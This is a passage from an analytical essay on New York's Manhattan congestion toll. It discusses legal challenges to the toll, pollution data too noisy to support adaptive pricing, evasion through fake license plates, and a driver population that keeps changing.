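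They also assume that the designer has the right to set incentives for as long as it likes. New York's toll rests on a state law and on federal approval, which the Trump administration tried to withdraw. A federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the government had no authority to do so (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government*). The government was still pursuing an appeal in November (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). Drivers who expect a court to abolish the toll have less reason to sell a car or move closer to a station. The designer of an adaptive toll would also need legal authority for every price the rule might produce.

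### Noisy measurements and changing populations

The MTA's anniversary press release cited a Cornell University study that found fine-particle pollution in the zone had fallen by 22%. The MTA's evaluation report from the same month found no significant change in fine particles or two nitrogen pollutants around the region. According to *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan* (Spangler, 2026), a city report in August 2026 found that almost none of the first year's measured changes in pollution were statistically significant. A designer who adjusted the toll monthly based on measured pollution could be reacting mostly to the weather.

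Some agents also avoid being observed. A joint task force in the New York region targets vehicles with fake, altered or covered license plates. By May 2026 it had issued more than 81,000 summonses and towed over 7,700 vehicles. The owners of those vehicles and other offenders it caught owed the participating agencies more than $67 million. These figures include tolls and roads beyond the Manhattan zone, but they show that a higher toll can encourage people to hide from the cameras as well as to drive less.

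The theorems assume that the same agents play in every round, but a city's drivers change all the time. People move, change jobs and buy or sell cars, and visitors may enter the zone only once. New York's cameras count vehicles, not people, so the entry figures don't show whether a commuter has learned to take the train or has moved away. To measure learning, the designer would need to follow the same drivers over time and protect their privacy well enough that they agree to take part.
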